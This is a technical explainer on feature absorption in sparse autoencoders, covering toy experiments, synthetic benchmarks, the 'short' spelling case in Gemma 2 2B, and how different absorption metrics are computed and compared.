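In the run with the larger coefficient, the child latent's encoder contains some of feature 0, unlike in the standard absorbed code. This is probably because feature 0 has to add 0.70 to the latent's activation, which is 0.70 when feature 1 is alone and 1.40 when both features are present. A negative offset can then keep the latent from firing when feature 0 appears by itself.

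### Overlapping features and a TopK limit

In the runs so far, every feature has its own orthogonal direction, which isn't possible in a language model that uses superposition. The same group also put ten features into nine dimensions, as close to orthogonal as possible, so any two have a cosine similarity of about ±0.1. Feature 0 fires on 25 percent of inputs and the other nine on 5 percent each, and feature 1 again fires only when feature 0 does.

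Absorption appeared between features 0 and 1 just as before. This is what the geometry would suggest, because such a small overlap hardly changes the incentive. For orthogonal features, a single latent pointing along the sum reduces the L1 cost of a joint input by 0.59. With an overlap of 0.11, the reduction is between 0.51 and 0.67, depending on the sign. The run isn't a clean test of overlap alone, however, because it used an L1 coefficient of 3e-2, a thousand times larger than in the first experiment. (Forcing the encoder and decoder to share weights removed the absorption in these toys, at some cost in reconstruction here.)

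The last variation replaces the L1 penalty with BatchTopK. BatchTopK works badly with only four latents, because a $k$ that is large relative to the dictionary leads the SAE to learn the wrong features. Chanin and colleagues therefore used 12 orthogonal features. The parent fires on 40 percent of inputs, the child on 60 percent of those, and the other ten features independently on 15 percent each. The SAE again absorbed the parent into the child, so it uses one fewer active latent whenever both are present.

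The paper gives that limit as $k = 2$ in the text but $k = 12$ in a figure caption. The text is almost certainly right, because a limit of 12 is far above the average of 2.14 active features, so absorbing features would not help the SAE stay within it.

### Larger artificial models can fail before they absorb

These toy models all have at most a dozen features. Plascencia's experiment, which found neither full recovery nor a merged pair in 3,500 training runs, used far more.

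The model has 256 features packed into 64 dimensions. They form 128 possible parent-child pairs, and the share of pairs that are nested varies. An ordinary feature fires on one input in 32. A nested child fires only when both its own draw and its parent's succeed, which happens on one input in 1,024. Feature strengths vary between 1 and 2, and the training set has 262,144 inputs.

The full plan has 165 settings, which combine 11 shares of nested pairs, five penalty weights and three dictionary widths, with 20 random starts for each setting. Plascencia ran ten settings exactly as specified, computing every update from the entire training set. The other 3,300 runs covered all 165 settings but used the usual small batches.

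Full recovery requires a separate latent for each of the 256 features, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. A third of the small-batch runs couldn't have achieved this because they had only 128 latents. The share of features recovered individually is more informative, but it was also very low. In the 200 runs that followed the specification, 215 of 51,200 features (0.42 percent) had their own latent. Most of these came from the one setting with 512 latents, where the share was 3.6 percent. None of the 165 small-batch settings averaged more than 4.6 percent.

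Plascencia calls this mix of good reconstruction, dense codes and unrecovered features a "diffuse phase". Longer training didn't help. Doubling the number of updates moved the median best cosine similarity from 0.727 to 0.729 in the 256-latent setting where latents and features matched best. Nesting made little difference either. The highest recovery rate was 4.6 percent with no nested pairs and 4.5 percent when every pair was nested.

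A rough calculation suggests one reason this problem is so much harder. In the four-feature toy model, a latent aligned with one feature receives no input from the others. In Plascencia's data without nesting, about eight features are active at once, and two random directions in 64 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.125. The other features therefore add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.54 to a latent's input, while the latent's own feature contributes between 1 and 2. A simple encoder will often confuse the two. This fits Plascencia's suggestion that the encoder may be partly responsible, but it doesn't rule out the other causes.

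The lack of merged pairs is weak evidence about absorption in particular. A nested child appears about 256 times in the whole training set. Its frequency is roughly a fiftieth of a child's frequency in Chanin and colleagues' toy model, so absorbing its parent improves sparsity by about a fiftieth as much. Parent and child strengths also vary independently, so a latent that writes them in a fixed ratio would often get those strengths wrong. Plascencia acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effects of hierarchy and rarity, because the nested children are rarer than ordinary features.

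The way an SAE enforces sparsity can greatly affect how many features it recovers from crowded data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with no hierarchy and an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct average L0. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none. (A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the input alone.) The BatchTopK SAE found only 3 features, even with a looser cutoff of 0.8.

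With more realistic frequencies, where some features were common and most were rare, TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three SAEs recovered between 7 and 9 percent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. All four SAEs still explained about 71 percent of the variance, so the reconstruction score did not reflect the differences in recovery. Tang and colleagues illustrate the same gap between reconstruction and recovery with four known features in a synthetic test called the Linear Representation Bench.

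Given these results, the small toy models show only that hierarchy and a sparsity penalty are enough to cause absorption in an SAE that would otherwise learn the right features. They don't show how often SAEs meet that condition, or how much of a real latent's poor recall comes from absorption. A remedy that works on four features could also fail in a crowded model, where the latents may not match individual features.

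### Benchmarks with built-in hierarchies

Zhang and colleagues also use artificial hierarchies, though they study the reverse failure, in which children collapse into their parent. In their data, several children can be active at once, and each contributes the shared parent direction plus a part of its own with size $\alpha$. If $k$ children are active, an L0 penalty of weight $\lambda$ makes it cheaper to use the parent alone when

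$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For example, if three children are active and $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, coding the children separately adds $3\lambda$ to the loss, while coding the parent alone adds $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of 0.75. The parent alone therefore gives a lower loss once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.375.

Trained TopK SAEs switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which all had 16 possible children, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's distinguishing parts. However, the parent never appears without a child in this data, so nothing corresponds to "silver", a word that starts with S and has no latent of its own. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a general latent develops exceptions.

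*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a much larger test. Its standard model has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, each with four children per parent and three levels below the root. A child can fire only if its parent does, siblings never fire together, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. The features also overlap, some are correlated, and a few are far more common than the rest. On average, 34 are active at once. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than the number of features, and takes 15 to 20 minutes to train on one H100 GPU.

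Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE on this data, each at several levels of sparsity. They scored every latent as a detector of the feature it matched best. The highest-scoring SAE, a Matryoshka SAE, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the same activations averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to separate cleanly. SAEs with a lower L0 had higher precision and lower recall.

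Low recall in sparse SAEs is consistent with absorption, but this result doesn't separate absorption from other causes. The dictionary has one latent for every four features, so feature hedging is bound to contribute, and correlation and overlap cause further errors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried a deeper hierarchy, with two children per parent and six levels below the root. The SAEs ranked in broadly the same order, with Matryoshka SAEs matching the true features best and standard L1 SAEs doing poorly.

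They don't report a separate absorption score, although the known hierarchy would make absorption easy to test directly. For each parent latent, one could compare recall on inputs where a child is active with recall on inputs where none is. A large gap would suggest absorption.

The same data could also show whether existing measures of absorption work. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used the data to check several scores from SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, against the true features. It left out the absorption score because that score diagnoses one specific failure rather than overall quality, so it did not test how well the score tracks absorption when the true hierarchy is known.

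## Tracing one case in a language model: the word "short"

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, unlike those of a toy model, so Chanin and colleagues had to argue for absorption from measurements. Their most detailed example is the word "short" in Gemma 2 2B. Anyone can repeat the analysis because Google DeepMind has published the model and the dictionary.

### The prompt and the position

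The dictionary is the Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Neuronpedia, a website that shows SAE latents next to text on which they fire, lists it as `gemma-scope-2b-pt-res/layer_3/width_16k/average_l0_59`. The "res" stands for residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Latent numbers only have meaning within one dictionary, so finding latent 6510 requires the full name.

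The prompt gives the model a few solved examples and then the word to test:

```
tartan has the first letter: T
mirth has the first letter: M
short has the first letter:
```

The model should continue with "S". When Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B ten solved examples, it identified first letters with high accuracy for tokens of every length, although it got worse at spelling whole tokens as they got longer. They tested only words that form a single token, such as " short" with its leading space, so the model never received the letters separately.

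They read the activation at the word "short" rather than at the final colon, where the answer appears. Around layer 18, the model's attention mechanism, which copies information between positions, moves the first letter from the word to the end of the prompt. At layer 3 this hasn't happened yet, so changing the activation on "short" can still change the answer.

### Finding latents 6510 and 1085

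Chanin and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe for the first letter on 80 percent of the tokens and kept the other 20 percent for testing, including tests of the SAEs. They then compared each letter's probe direction with the encoder direction of every latent and chose the closest match. For most letters, one or two latents stand out clearly. Choosing the latent with a k-sparse probe at $k = 1$ gives almost the same results.

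Latent 6510 is the closest match for S, with an F1 of 0.81 as a detector of words that start with S. In a sample prompt, it fires on every such word except "short", where latent 1085 fires instead. Latent 1085 responds to variants of that one word, including "short" and "SHORT", and someone who saw it alone would have little reason to connect it with spelling.

### How much of the "S" direction each latent writes

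If $p$ is the probe direction, scaled to length 1, then a latent with activation $z$ and decoder column $d$ adds this much of $p$ to the reconstruction:

$$z\,(d \cdot p)$$

When the decoder column also has length 1, $d \cdot p$ is its cosine similarity with $p$. For latent 1085 it is 0.12, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as 6510 fires on other S words, so the two contributions are about equal.

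| | Cosine with the probe | Activation, relative to 6510 | Amount of "S" written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 6510 on another S word | about 0.6 | 1 | about 0.6 |
| Latent 1085 on "short" | 0.12 | about 5 | about 0.6 |

A cosine similarity of 0.12 is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02.

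Still, only 1.4 percent (0.12 squared) of the squared length of latent 1085's decoder column lies along the probe direction. In the fully absorbed toy code, the parent made up half of the child's column. The "S" component of latent 1085 matters only because the latent fires so strongly, so it is easy to overlook when reading decoder directions alone.

### Ablating latent 1085

This arithmetic shows that the reconstruction contains the "S" direction, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, Chanin and colleagues inserted the SAE into the model and ablated one latent at a time. They also added back the SAE's reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE does not capture, so that inserting the SAE would not itself change the model's output. Any change in the output therefore comes from the ablation.

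Their measure of the answer is a logit difference. A logit is the raw score that the model gives a possible next token before converting scores into probabilities. If $g_0$ is the logit of the correct capital letter and $g_1$ to $g_{25}$ are the logits of the other 25 capitals, the measure is

$$m = g_0 - \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_{25}}{25}$$

The metric is the score of the right letter minus the average score of the 25 wrong ones. Ablating latent 1085 changed it by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. A drop of 6 makes the probability of S about 400 times smaller relative to the geometric mean of the other letters' probabilities, since $e^6 \approx 403$.

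The measure $m$ can change very little even when the model's answer changes. If the logit of a single wrong letter rose by 10 and nothing else changed, the model might well switch to that letter, but $m$ would fall by only 0.4. Chanin and colleagues also tried subtracting the highest wrong logit instead of the average. This made little difference to their absorption rate, the metric they built from cases like this one.

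The first ablation shows that 1085's overlap with the probe is not just a coincidence. The score collapsed even though the reconstruction error and the other latents were still in place, so the first letter is unlikely to reach the answer mainly through the error or through many latents that each contribute a little.

But latent 1085 presumably also carries most of what identifies the word. Perhaps the model failed because it could no longer tell which word it was supposed to spell. To test this, Chanin and colleagues removed the probe direction from the latent's decoder column before ablating it:

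$$d' = d - (d \cdot p)\,p$$

The ablation now deletes everything latent 1085 writes except its "S" component. The large effect disappeared even though this removes nearly 99 percent of the column's squared length. Losing the word's identity therefore can't explain the first result by itself.

Chanin and colleagues conclude that the component along the probe direction is responsible for the model's behavior. This is probably right, but the two tests don't quite establish it. The same results would appear if the model could get the letter from either the "S" direction or the word's identity. The first ablation would remove both and make the answer worse, while the second would remove only the word's identity, so the model could still get the letter from the "S" direction. Deleting only the "S" component of latent 1085 would distinguish the two explanations.

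### Could the "starts with S" feature be absent?

Calling this "absorption" assumes that the model represents two things on this token, the word "short" and the fact that it starts with S. The model may instead have a single direction for "short" that happens to partly align with the "S" direction. Latent 1085 would then describe the model accurately, and it would be correct for latent 6510 not to fire.

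For this one word, the two accounts can describe the same activation vector, one as a sum of two features and the other as a single feature. The fact that the SAE used one latent doesn't show which account is right, because a sparsity penalty favors one latent either way. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a critique of methods that study each layer's activations in isolation, argues more generally that a model need not use the sparsest description of its activations. An SAE trained on one layer therefore can't reveal whether the model works with combined features or separate ones.

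The probe addresses part of the objection. It has to use the same direction for S on every word, and there are far too many words for it to memorise individually. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts 168,964 suitable tokens in the model's vocabulary, compared with 2,304 probe weights per letter. When the probe classifies "short" correctly, the activation for "short" very likely has something in common with those for "silver" and "sand". But a probe can't show whether the model stores that shared part as a separate feature or as a fixed part of "short".

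The ablations also show that the shared direction affects the answer. Deleting the part unique to "short" did no damage, but it should have if later layers worked out the first letter only from that part. This is fairly strong evidence that the model handles the first letter of "short" much as it handles that of other S words.

The ablations don't show whether the probe direction is the model's own feature or only close to it. *Looking for feature absorption automatically*, which turns the "short" example into a small formal model, notes that researchers can ablate latents but can't directly ablate features. They ablate the probe direction instead, and ablating a direction near the true one would also have an effect.

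This uncertainty changes little for someone using latent 6510 as a detector. Either way, the latent doesn't fire on "short", even though the word starts with S and the model can identify its first letter. The uncertainty matters more for claims about how the model is organised.

Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, trained probes on token embeddings, the vectors that enter a model before its first layer. In three of four models with roughly 7 billion parameters, including Gemma 7B, the probes recovered the first letter more than 80 percent of the time. Accuracy fell for later letters, which the models seem to reconstruct in higher layers. The probes were non-linear because a linear one failed. Since linear probes do work on Gemma 2 2B's later activations, the early layers may turn the first letter into a direction of its own. This evidence is indirect, because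 the two studies used different models and word lists, and neither tested the explanation directly.

### What happens inside a latent that doesn't fire

The main latent's pre-activation, the number its encoder computes before the activation function determines whether the latent fires, offers another way to address the objection. If the feature were absent, this number should not be unusual. Zhang, Lin and colleagues examined it in SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using the same spelling task and looking at tokens where a more specific latent fired and the main latent didn't.

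In TopK SAEs with $k = 20$, the main latent's pre-activation was positive on 85 to 96 percent of these tokens, compared with 2 to 12 percent for a random latent. So the main latent usually responded to the token, but at least 20 other latents responded more strongly, which kept it out of the top $k$. It generally ranked far below the cutoff. In SAEs with $k$ at 80 or more, its median rank was between 500 and 2,900.

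This counts against the idea that the parent is simply missing, but a random latent is a weak comparison. Some latents have positive pre-activations on almost everything, so it would be better to compare the same latent's values on words that don't start with the letter. The mechanism also differs from the one in the "short" case. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, so latent 6510 activates whenever its pre-activation exceeds its own threshold, regardless of the other latents' values. Comparing its pre-activation on "short" with its values on words like "table" would be a direct check that takes little compute.

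The objection seems correct for some words. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that the latents for B and M miss many Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-" and "me-", and that the model encodes the first letters of these verbs only weakly. Even among the verbs that the probe classified correctly and the main latents missed, only 1 of 84 for B and 6 of 243 for M met their test for absorption. "Short" is different because ablating a single latent has a large effect on the answer.

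### A second case, and whether the absorbing latent is a child

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also traced a case in which one latent absorbs hundreds of words. In a TopK SAE with about 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40, latent 3477 is the main latent for S, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.77. It misses 682 of the S tokens in the test set. Other latents absorb 486 of these. Of those 486, latent 2108, which fires on the letter sequence "st", absorbs 306, including "stasis" and "STOR".

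Latent 2108 has a cosine similarity of 0.48 with the probe, four times that of latent 1085. On eight example tokens, it writes between 1.1 and 2.1 times as much of the "S" direction as the activation contains. The toy models predict this kind of excess when a latent has to write parent and child in a fixed ratio. The examples suggest that the ratio isn't fixed in the language model. Latent 2108 fires almost equally strongly on "stal" and "STOR" (22.2 and 21.6), but the figures imply that the activation for "STOR" contains about 1.8 times as much of the "S" direction as the one for "stal". This difference is easier to explain if the model represents the letter partly separately from the "st" sequence, although other differences between the two tokens could contribute.

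Only 56 percent of the tokens that activate latent 2108 start with S. The rest contain "st" elsewhere, as in "isStatic" and "RestController". Zhang, Lin and colleagues argue from cases like this that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, neither of which contains the other, rather than a child absorbing its parent. They report that none of 7,067 absorbing latents fired mostly on tokens that also activated its main latent.

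That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because absorption itself stops the main latent from firing on the shared tokens. About half of the tokens that activate the examined absorbing latents don't start with the relevant letter, which is better evidence. Some of these latents respond to a word and its translations, such as "love", "Liebe" and "amor". Latent 1085 looks more like a true child, since the known variants of "short" all start with S.

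The parent may not be exactly "starts with S" either. The latents that Zhang, Lin and colleagues matched to letters also fired on 25 to 90 percent of tokens with the letter in second place, so "has this letter near the start" often describes them better. Under that description, "short" would still be a positive case, and so would some of latent 2108's apparent exceptions, such as "estanding".

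## How to compute an absorption score

Tracing the word "short" took several tests. To compare SAEs, researchers run a similar analysis on thousands of words and combine the results into one score. Two such scores are in common use, and they can differ a lot for the same SAE.

The absorption rate, from Chanin and colleagues, is the share of words on which no main latent activates and one other latent clearly supplies the letter instead. The absorption score, from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), is the average share of the letter's direction that comes from latents other than the main ones. For both, 0 means the test detected no absorption, and 1 means it detected complete absorption on every word.

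### Finding the probe directions and the main latents

Both metrics begin with the same steps:

1. List every token in the model's vocabulary that contains only English letters, with an optional leading space. Label each one with its first letter, ignoring case.
2. Assign 80 percent of the tokens to a training set and 20 percent to a test set.
3. Run the model and record the activation vector at each word's position, in the layer that the SAE reads.
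4. For each letter, train a logistic-regression probe on the training activations. Scale its weights to length 1 to get the letter's direction, $p$.
5. Run the SAE on the same activations. For each letter, train another probe on the latents with an L1 penalty, and rank the latents by their weights.
6. Fit an ordinary probe on the top latent alone, then on the top two, and so on. The top latent is always a main latent. Add the next one if it raises F1 by more than 0.03, and stop when it doesn't.

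Chanin and colleagues used an L1 coefficient of 0.01 in step 5 and tried up to 15 latents in step 6. SAEBench tries up to 10 and keeps the same F1 threshold. The original code is a Python package called `sae_spelling`. According to its entry in the software index Ecosyste.ms, it has a function called `get_alpha_tokens()` for step 1 and a `FeatureAbsorptionCalculator` for the later steps.

Step 6 keeps ordinary feature splitting from counting as absorption. In the SAE with separate latents for lowercase and capital L, the lowercase latent doesn't fire on "LIFT", but the capital latent does, so "LIFT" no longer counts as a miss once both are main latents.

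Chanin and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.03 after inspecting such cases. They found that a real split, like the one for L, typically raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1, far more than other latents did. They think any threshold from 0.01 to 0.05 would work well.

The rule can still go wrong, because it considers one latent at a time. Suppose F1 rises from 0.70 to 0.72, 0.74 and 0.76 as latents are added. No step exceeds 0.03, so only the top latent is a main latent, and the other three become candidates for absorbing it. Conversely, an absorbing latent that covers many words could raise F1 by more than 0.03, which would make it a main latent and hide the absorption.

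Some researchers also exclude letters that the model or the SAE represents poorly. Cao and colleagues count a latent as representing a first letter only if the latent's F1 exceeds 0.4. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) averages only over letters whose probe on the model's activations has an F1 above 0.6.

### The absorption rate

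The rate automates the ablation test from the "short" example. For each letter:

1. Find the test words that start with the letter and that the probe classifies correctly. These are the probe's true positives.
2. Among them, keep the words on which every main latent has an activation of zero. If there are more than 200, pick 200 at random.
3. Put each word into the spelling prompt and insert the SAE at the word's position, along with its reconstruction error. Estimate how much zeroing each latent would reduce $m$, the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the others.
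4. Take the latent with the largest reduction. The word is a case of absorption if this latent's cosine similarity with $p$ is above 0.025 and its reduction is at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.
5. Divide the number of cases by the number of true positives:

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorbed words}}{\text{number of probe true positives}}$$

If step 2 used a sample, the count has to be scaled up before the division. Suppose the probe correctly classifies 3,000 words that start with S, and the main latents miss 600 of them. If 50 of 200 words sampled from those 600 pass the test, the estimated total is 150, and the absorption rate is 5 percent. The standard error from sampling is about half a percentage point.

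In this example, the main latents fail to fire on 20 percent of the words, but the absorption rate is only 5 percent. On the other 15 percent, no single latent passes the test as their replacement. A low absorption rate therefore doesn't mean that a latent has high recall.

The denominator leaves out words that the probe misclassifies. Their activations may not contain the letter in a form that any latent could detect, so the SAE should not be judged on them.

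#### Estimating the ablations

Exact ablation requires a separate run of the model for each active latent. With 200 words for each of 26 letters and 59 active latents per word, evaluating one SAE could take about 307,000 runs. The cap of 200 words per letter limits the computation, as does integrated gradients, which estimates the effects of all latents together.

A gradient measures how quickly $m$ changes as a latent's activation changes. The method scales the latents' activations from zero up to their actual values, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies each average by the latent's activation:

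$$\text{effect}_i \approx z_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}(\alpha z)\, d\alpha$$

Here $z$ is the full list of latent activations and $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$. If $m$ depended linearly on the latents, the result would equal the exact ablation effect. Language models aren't linear, so these values can differ, for example when two latents carry the same information and either alone would be enough.

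Anyone rewriting the code should check the sign, because Chanin and colleagues describe an effect that lowers $m$ as negative, but their pseudocode subtracts the new value of $m$ from the original, which makes the same effect positive. Step 4 should choose the latent whose removal lowers $m$ the most.

#### Why 0.025 and 1.0

Chanin and colleagues chose both thresholds by inspecting examples, and they describe them as rough midpoints of ranges that work about equally well.

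The cosine threshold mainly saves compute by filtering out latents that are plainly unrelated to the letter before ablation. *A is for Absorption* reports that most of the absorbing latents it found had a cosine similarity with the probe of about 0.05 to 0.15, and suggests that nearly any threshold between 0 and 0.05 should work. The filter is loose because, in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, roughly one random direction in nine would exceed the 0.025 threshold. If 59 latents are active, about seven could pass by chance, so most of the evidence has to come from the ablation.

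The required lead of 1.0 ensures that the effect is large and that one latent is responsible for it. "Short" passes with a lead of more than 5. Chanin and colleagues say any value from 0.5 to 3.0 should work just as well, and that they picked 1.0 partly because it is a round number.

#### What the rate leaves out

Chanin and colleagues made the absorption rate conservative because they wanted to prove that absorption happens in real SAEs. A word doesn't count if the main latent fires even slightly, so the rate misses partial absorption. A word also doesn't count if two latents contribute equally, since neither has the required lead. Chanin and colleagues say the rate probably underestimates the true amount of absorption.

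The metric also stops working in later layers. Once attention has moved information about the first letter to the end of the prompt, around layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, ablating latents at the word has little effect on the answer. The measured absorption rate would fall towards zero even if the SAE absorbed as much as before. Chanin and colleagues therefore measured only layers 0 to 17, which leaves out the last 8 of the model's 26 layers.

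The cutoff will be different in other models, but activation patching can locate it. This means replacing the activation at one layer and position with one from another run and checking whether the answer changes. In layers where patching the word's position no longer changes the predicted letter, ablating latents at that position can't reveal absorption.

Finally, the model must be able to do the task in a prompt and answer with a single token. If it often gets the letter wrong, the ablations can measure less. In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, kubadvorak varied the difficulty of the spelling task. The ablation metric changed with the model's accuracy, while a metric based on projections stayed flat.

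### The absorption score

In an appendix, Chanin and colleagues suggest three changes to make the metric more flexible. It could measure how much of the probe direction a latent contributes instead of ablating the latent, allow several absorbing latents, and allow the main latents to fire weakly. Chanin and Demian Till wrote the absorption part of SAEBench, which includes all three changes. SAEBench's contributors had inspected individual cases and found that in some SAEs, most absorption was partial, shared among several latents, or both.

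As in the "short" example, a latent's contribution to the letter's direction is $z\,(d \cdot p)$. Let $M$ be the sum of the main latents' contributions, and let $a \cdot p$ be the amount of the letter's direction in the model's own activation. For each test word:

1. Check that the probe classifies the word's first letter correctly. If it doesn't, leave the word out.
2. Check that $M < a \cdot p$, meaning that the main latents supply less of the letter's direction than the model's activation contains.
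3. Among the other latents, find those with a positive contribution and a cosine similarity with $p$ of at least $\tau_{\text{ps}}$. Add up the largest contributions, using at most $A_{\text{max}}$ latents, and call the sum $A$.
4. Check that $A$ is at least a share $\tau_{\text{pa}}$ of the model's projection:

$$\frac{A}{a \cdot p} \ge \tau_{\text{pa}}$$

5. If the word passes these checks, its score is

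$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{A}{A + M}$$

A word scores 0 if the probe classifies it correctly but it fails check 2 or 4. The SAE's overall score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly.

Karvonen and colleagues list these default settings:

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| F1 increase needed to add a main latent | 0.03 | Same as in the original metric |
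| $\tau_{\text{ps}}$, minimum cosine similarity | −1 | Excludes no latent |
| $\tau_{\text{pa}}$, minimum share of the projection | 0 | Excludes no word |
| $A_{\text{max}}$, maximum number of absorbing latents | Dictionary size | Sets no limit |

With these defaults, every active latent other than the main latents counts as absorbing if it makes any positive contribution in the letter's direction. Negative contributions don't count, so small accidental overlaps add up instead of cancelling out.

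The defaults also tie the score closely to recall. When the main latents don't activate, $M$ is zero and the formula reduces to $A/A$, so the word scores 1 even if the other latents contribute very little. In the earlier example, where the main latents miss 600 of 3,000 words, those words alone would normally make the average score at least 0.20, compared with an absorption rate of 0.05.

(If no other latent contributes anything either, the formula gives zero divided by zero. An implementation needs a rule for that case, and a score of 0 makes the most sense because nothing has absorbed the letter.)

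The score counts partial absorption because $M$ can be positive. When a main latent fires at a fifth of its usual strength, other latents can usually contribute too, and the score measures how the contributions are split. It counts absorption shared among several latents because $A$ is a sum. The score can also be used in late layers because it requires only the word's activation, the SAE and the probe. The probe must still be able to detect the letter at that position, even if the model no longer uses it from there. But without the ablation, the score no longer tests whether the model uses what the absorbing latents contribute.

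The model's projection is used in checks 2 and 4 but not in the final fraction. The score therefore measures how the SAE divides the reconstructed part of the letter's direction among its latents, not how much of that direction it reconstructs. Check 2 can also make the score jump. For example, if the model's projection is 10 and another latent supplies 1, the score is $1/10.9$, or about 0.09, when the main latent supplies 9.9, but 0 when it supplies 10.

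### Scoring the same words both ways

For an invented word that starts with S, the model's projection onto the "starts with S" direction is 10. The main latent contributes 2, and two other latents contribute 6 and 1. Together they contribute 9, leaving 1 unexplained.

The main latent supplies less than 10, so the word passes check 2. With the default settings, both of the other latents count as absorbing, so

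$$A = 6 + 1 = 7, \qquad M = 2, \qquad \frac{A}{A+M} = \frac{7}{9} \approx 0.78$$

However, the main latent fired on this word, so the word skips the ablation test and isn't added to the numerator of the absorption rate. It still counts in the denominator as one of the probe's true positives.

The table adds four more words, each with a model projection of 10. To calculate the absorption rate, we assume that a latent's ablation effect is proportional to its contribution and that a contribution of 6 is large enough to pass.

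| Word | Main latent | Other latents | Absorption score | Case for the absorption rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 and 1 | 0.78 | No, the main latent fired |
| B | 0 | 6 and 1 | 1 | Yes |
| C | 0 | 3, 3 and 3 | 1 | No, no latent leads |
| D | 8 | 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.16 | No, the main latent fired |
| E | 2 | none | 0 | No, the main latent fired |
| Average | | | 0.59 | 0.20 |

The main latent does not activate on words B and C, so using it as a detector would give a false negative on both. Only B counts towards the absorption rate, because the contribution in C is split among three latents. On word D, the main latent makes most of the expected contribution, and the score of 0.16 comes from three small contributions by other latents.

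Words A and E have equally weak main latents, but A scores 0.78 and E scores 0. In A, other latents make up most of the shortfall. In E, nothing does, so the SAE has failed to reconstruct most of the letter's direction, which is a different failure from absorption.

### Full absorption and other variants

There is also a stricter measure, called full absorption, which is close to the original rate but uses projections in place of ablation. Dalili and Mahdavi, who propose an SAE that represents each feature with a group of latents, describe it in detail. A word counts as fully absorbed if:

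1. the probe classifies it correctly;
2. every main latent has an activation below $10^{-8}$, which is effectively zero;
3. the latent with the largest contribution supplies at least 40 percent of the model's projection; and
4. that latent's cosine similarity with the probe is at least 0.025.

Full absorption is a share of words, like the absorption rate, because each word either counts or doesn't. In the table above, only word B would count. Word C fails because each of its latents supplies just 30 percent of the projection. Unlike the absorption rate, full absorption doesn't require the top latent to lead the next one by any margin, and it can be used at every layer where the probe works.

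*AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes an SAE for features that can point in two opposite directions, gives the same two thresholds, 0.025 and 0.4, in its description of SAEBench's absorption test. Those aren't the defaults that Karvonen and colleagues list. Dalili and Mahdavi also report an average score that, they say, follows the benchmark's rule, but its settings are stricter than the published defaults:

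| Version | Minimum cosine similarity | Minimum share of the projection | Maximum absorbing latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues, average score | −1 | 0 | No limit |
| Dalili and Mahdavi, average score | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Dalili and Mahdavi, full absorption | 0.025 | 0.4 | 1 |

These differences can have a large effect. With the middle row's settings, word D would score 0 instead of 0.16, because its other latents together supply only 15 percent of the projection. If the latent that contributes 6 on word B had a cosine similarity of 0.08, the word would count as fully absorbed but have an average score of 0.

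Something like this probably happened in Dalili and Mahdavi's results. For one TopK SAE on GPT-2, full absorption was 22.0 percent, but the average score was 11.6 percent. With SAEBench's published defaults, the average couldn't be lower than the full absorption rate, because any fully absorbed word scores 1. The most likely reason it was lower here is the higher cosine threshold for the average score.

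Zhang, Lin and colleagues report an "absorption rate" that differs from the measure Chanin and colleagues report under the same name. Theirs is the share of correctly classified test tokens that are absorbed, and they detect absorption with the probe and two SAEBench thresholds rather than with ablation.

The averaging method can also affect the score. Karvonen and colleagues describe averaging over all correctly classified words, while Dalili and Mahdavi average within each letter first and then across letters. Suppose the letter S has 3,000 words with an average score of 0.1, and the letter X has 50 words with an average score of 0.5. Averaging over all words gives about 0.11, and averaging over the two letters gives 0.30.

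### Running the test and reading the charts

SAEBench plots one minus the absorption score so that higher is better, as with its other metrics. Word A's score of 0.78 would appear as 0.22. A reported "absorption" of 0.9 could therefore mean that an SAE absorbs almost everything or almost nothing, depending on whether the paper reports the score itself or one minus the score.

The benchmark accepts any SAE that has `encode()` and `decode()` functions. Its code is still changing, and SAEBench's package description, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, recommends a branch called `stable_paper_version` for reproducing the paper's results. That branch pins the version of every library it depends on. Someone comparing a new SAE with the published scores should either use that branch or rescore the older SAEs with the current code. Any reported result should include the thresholds used,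 since the benchmark's name doesn't determine them.

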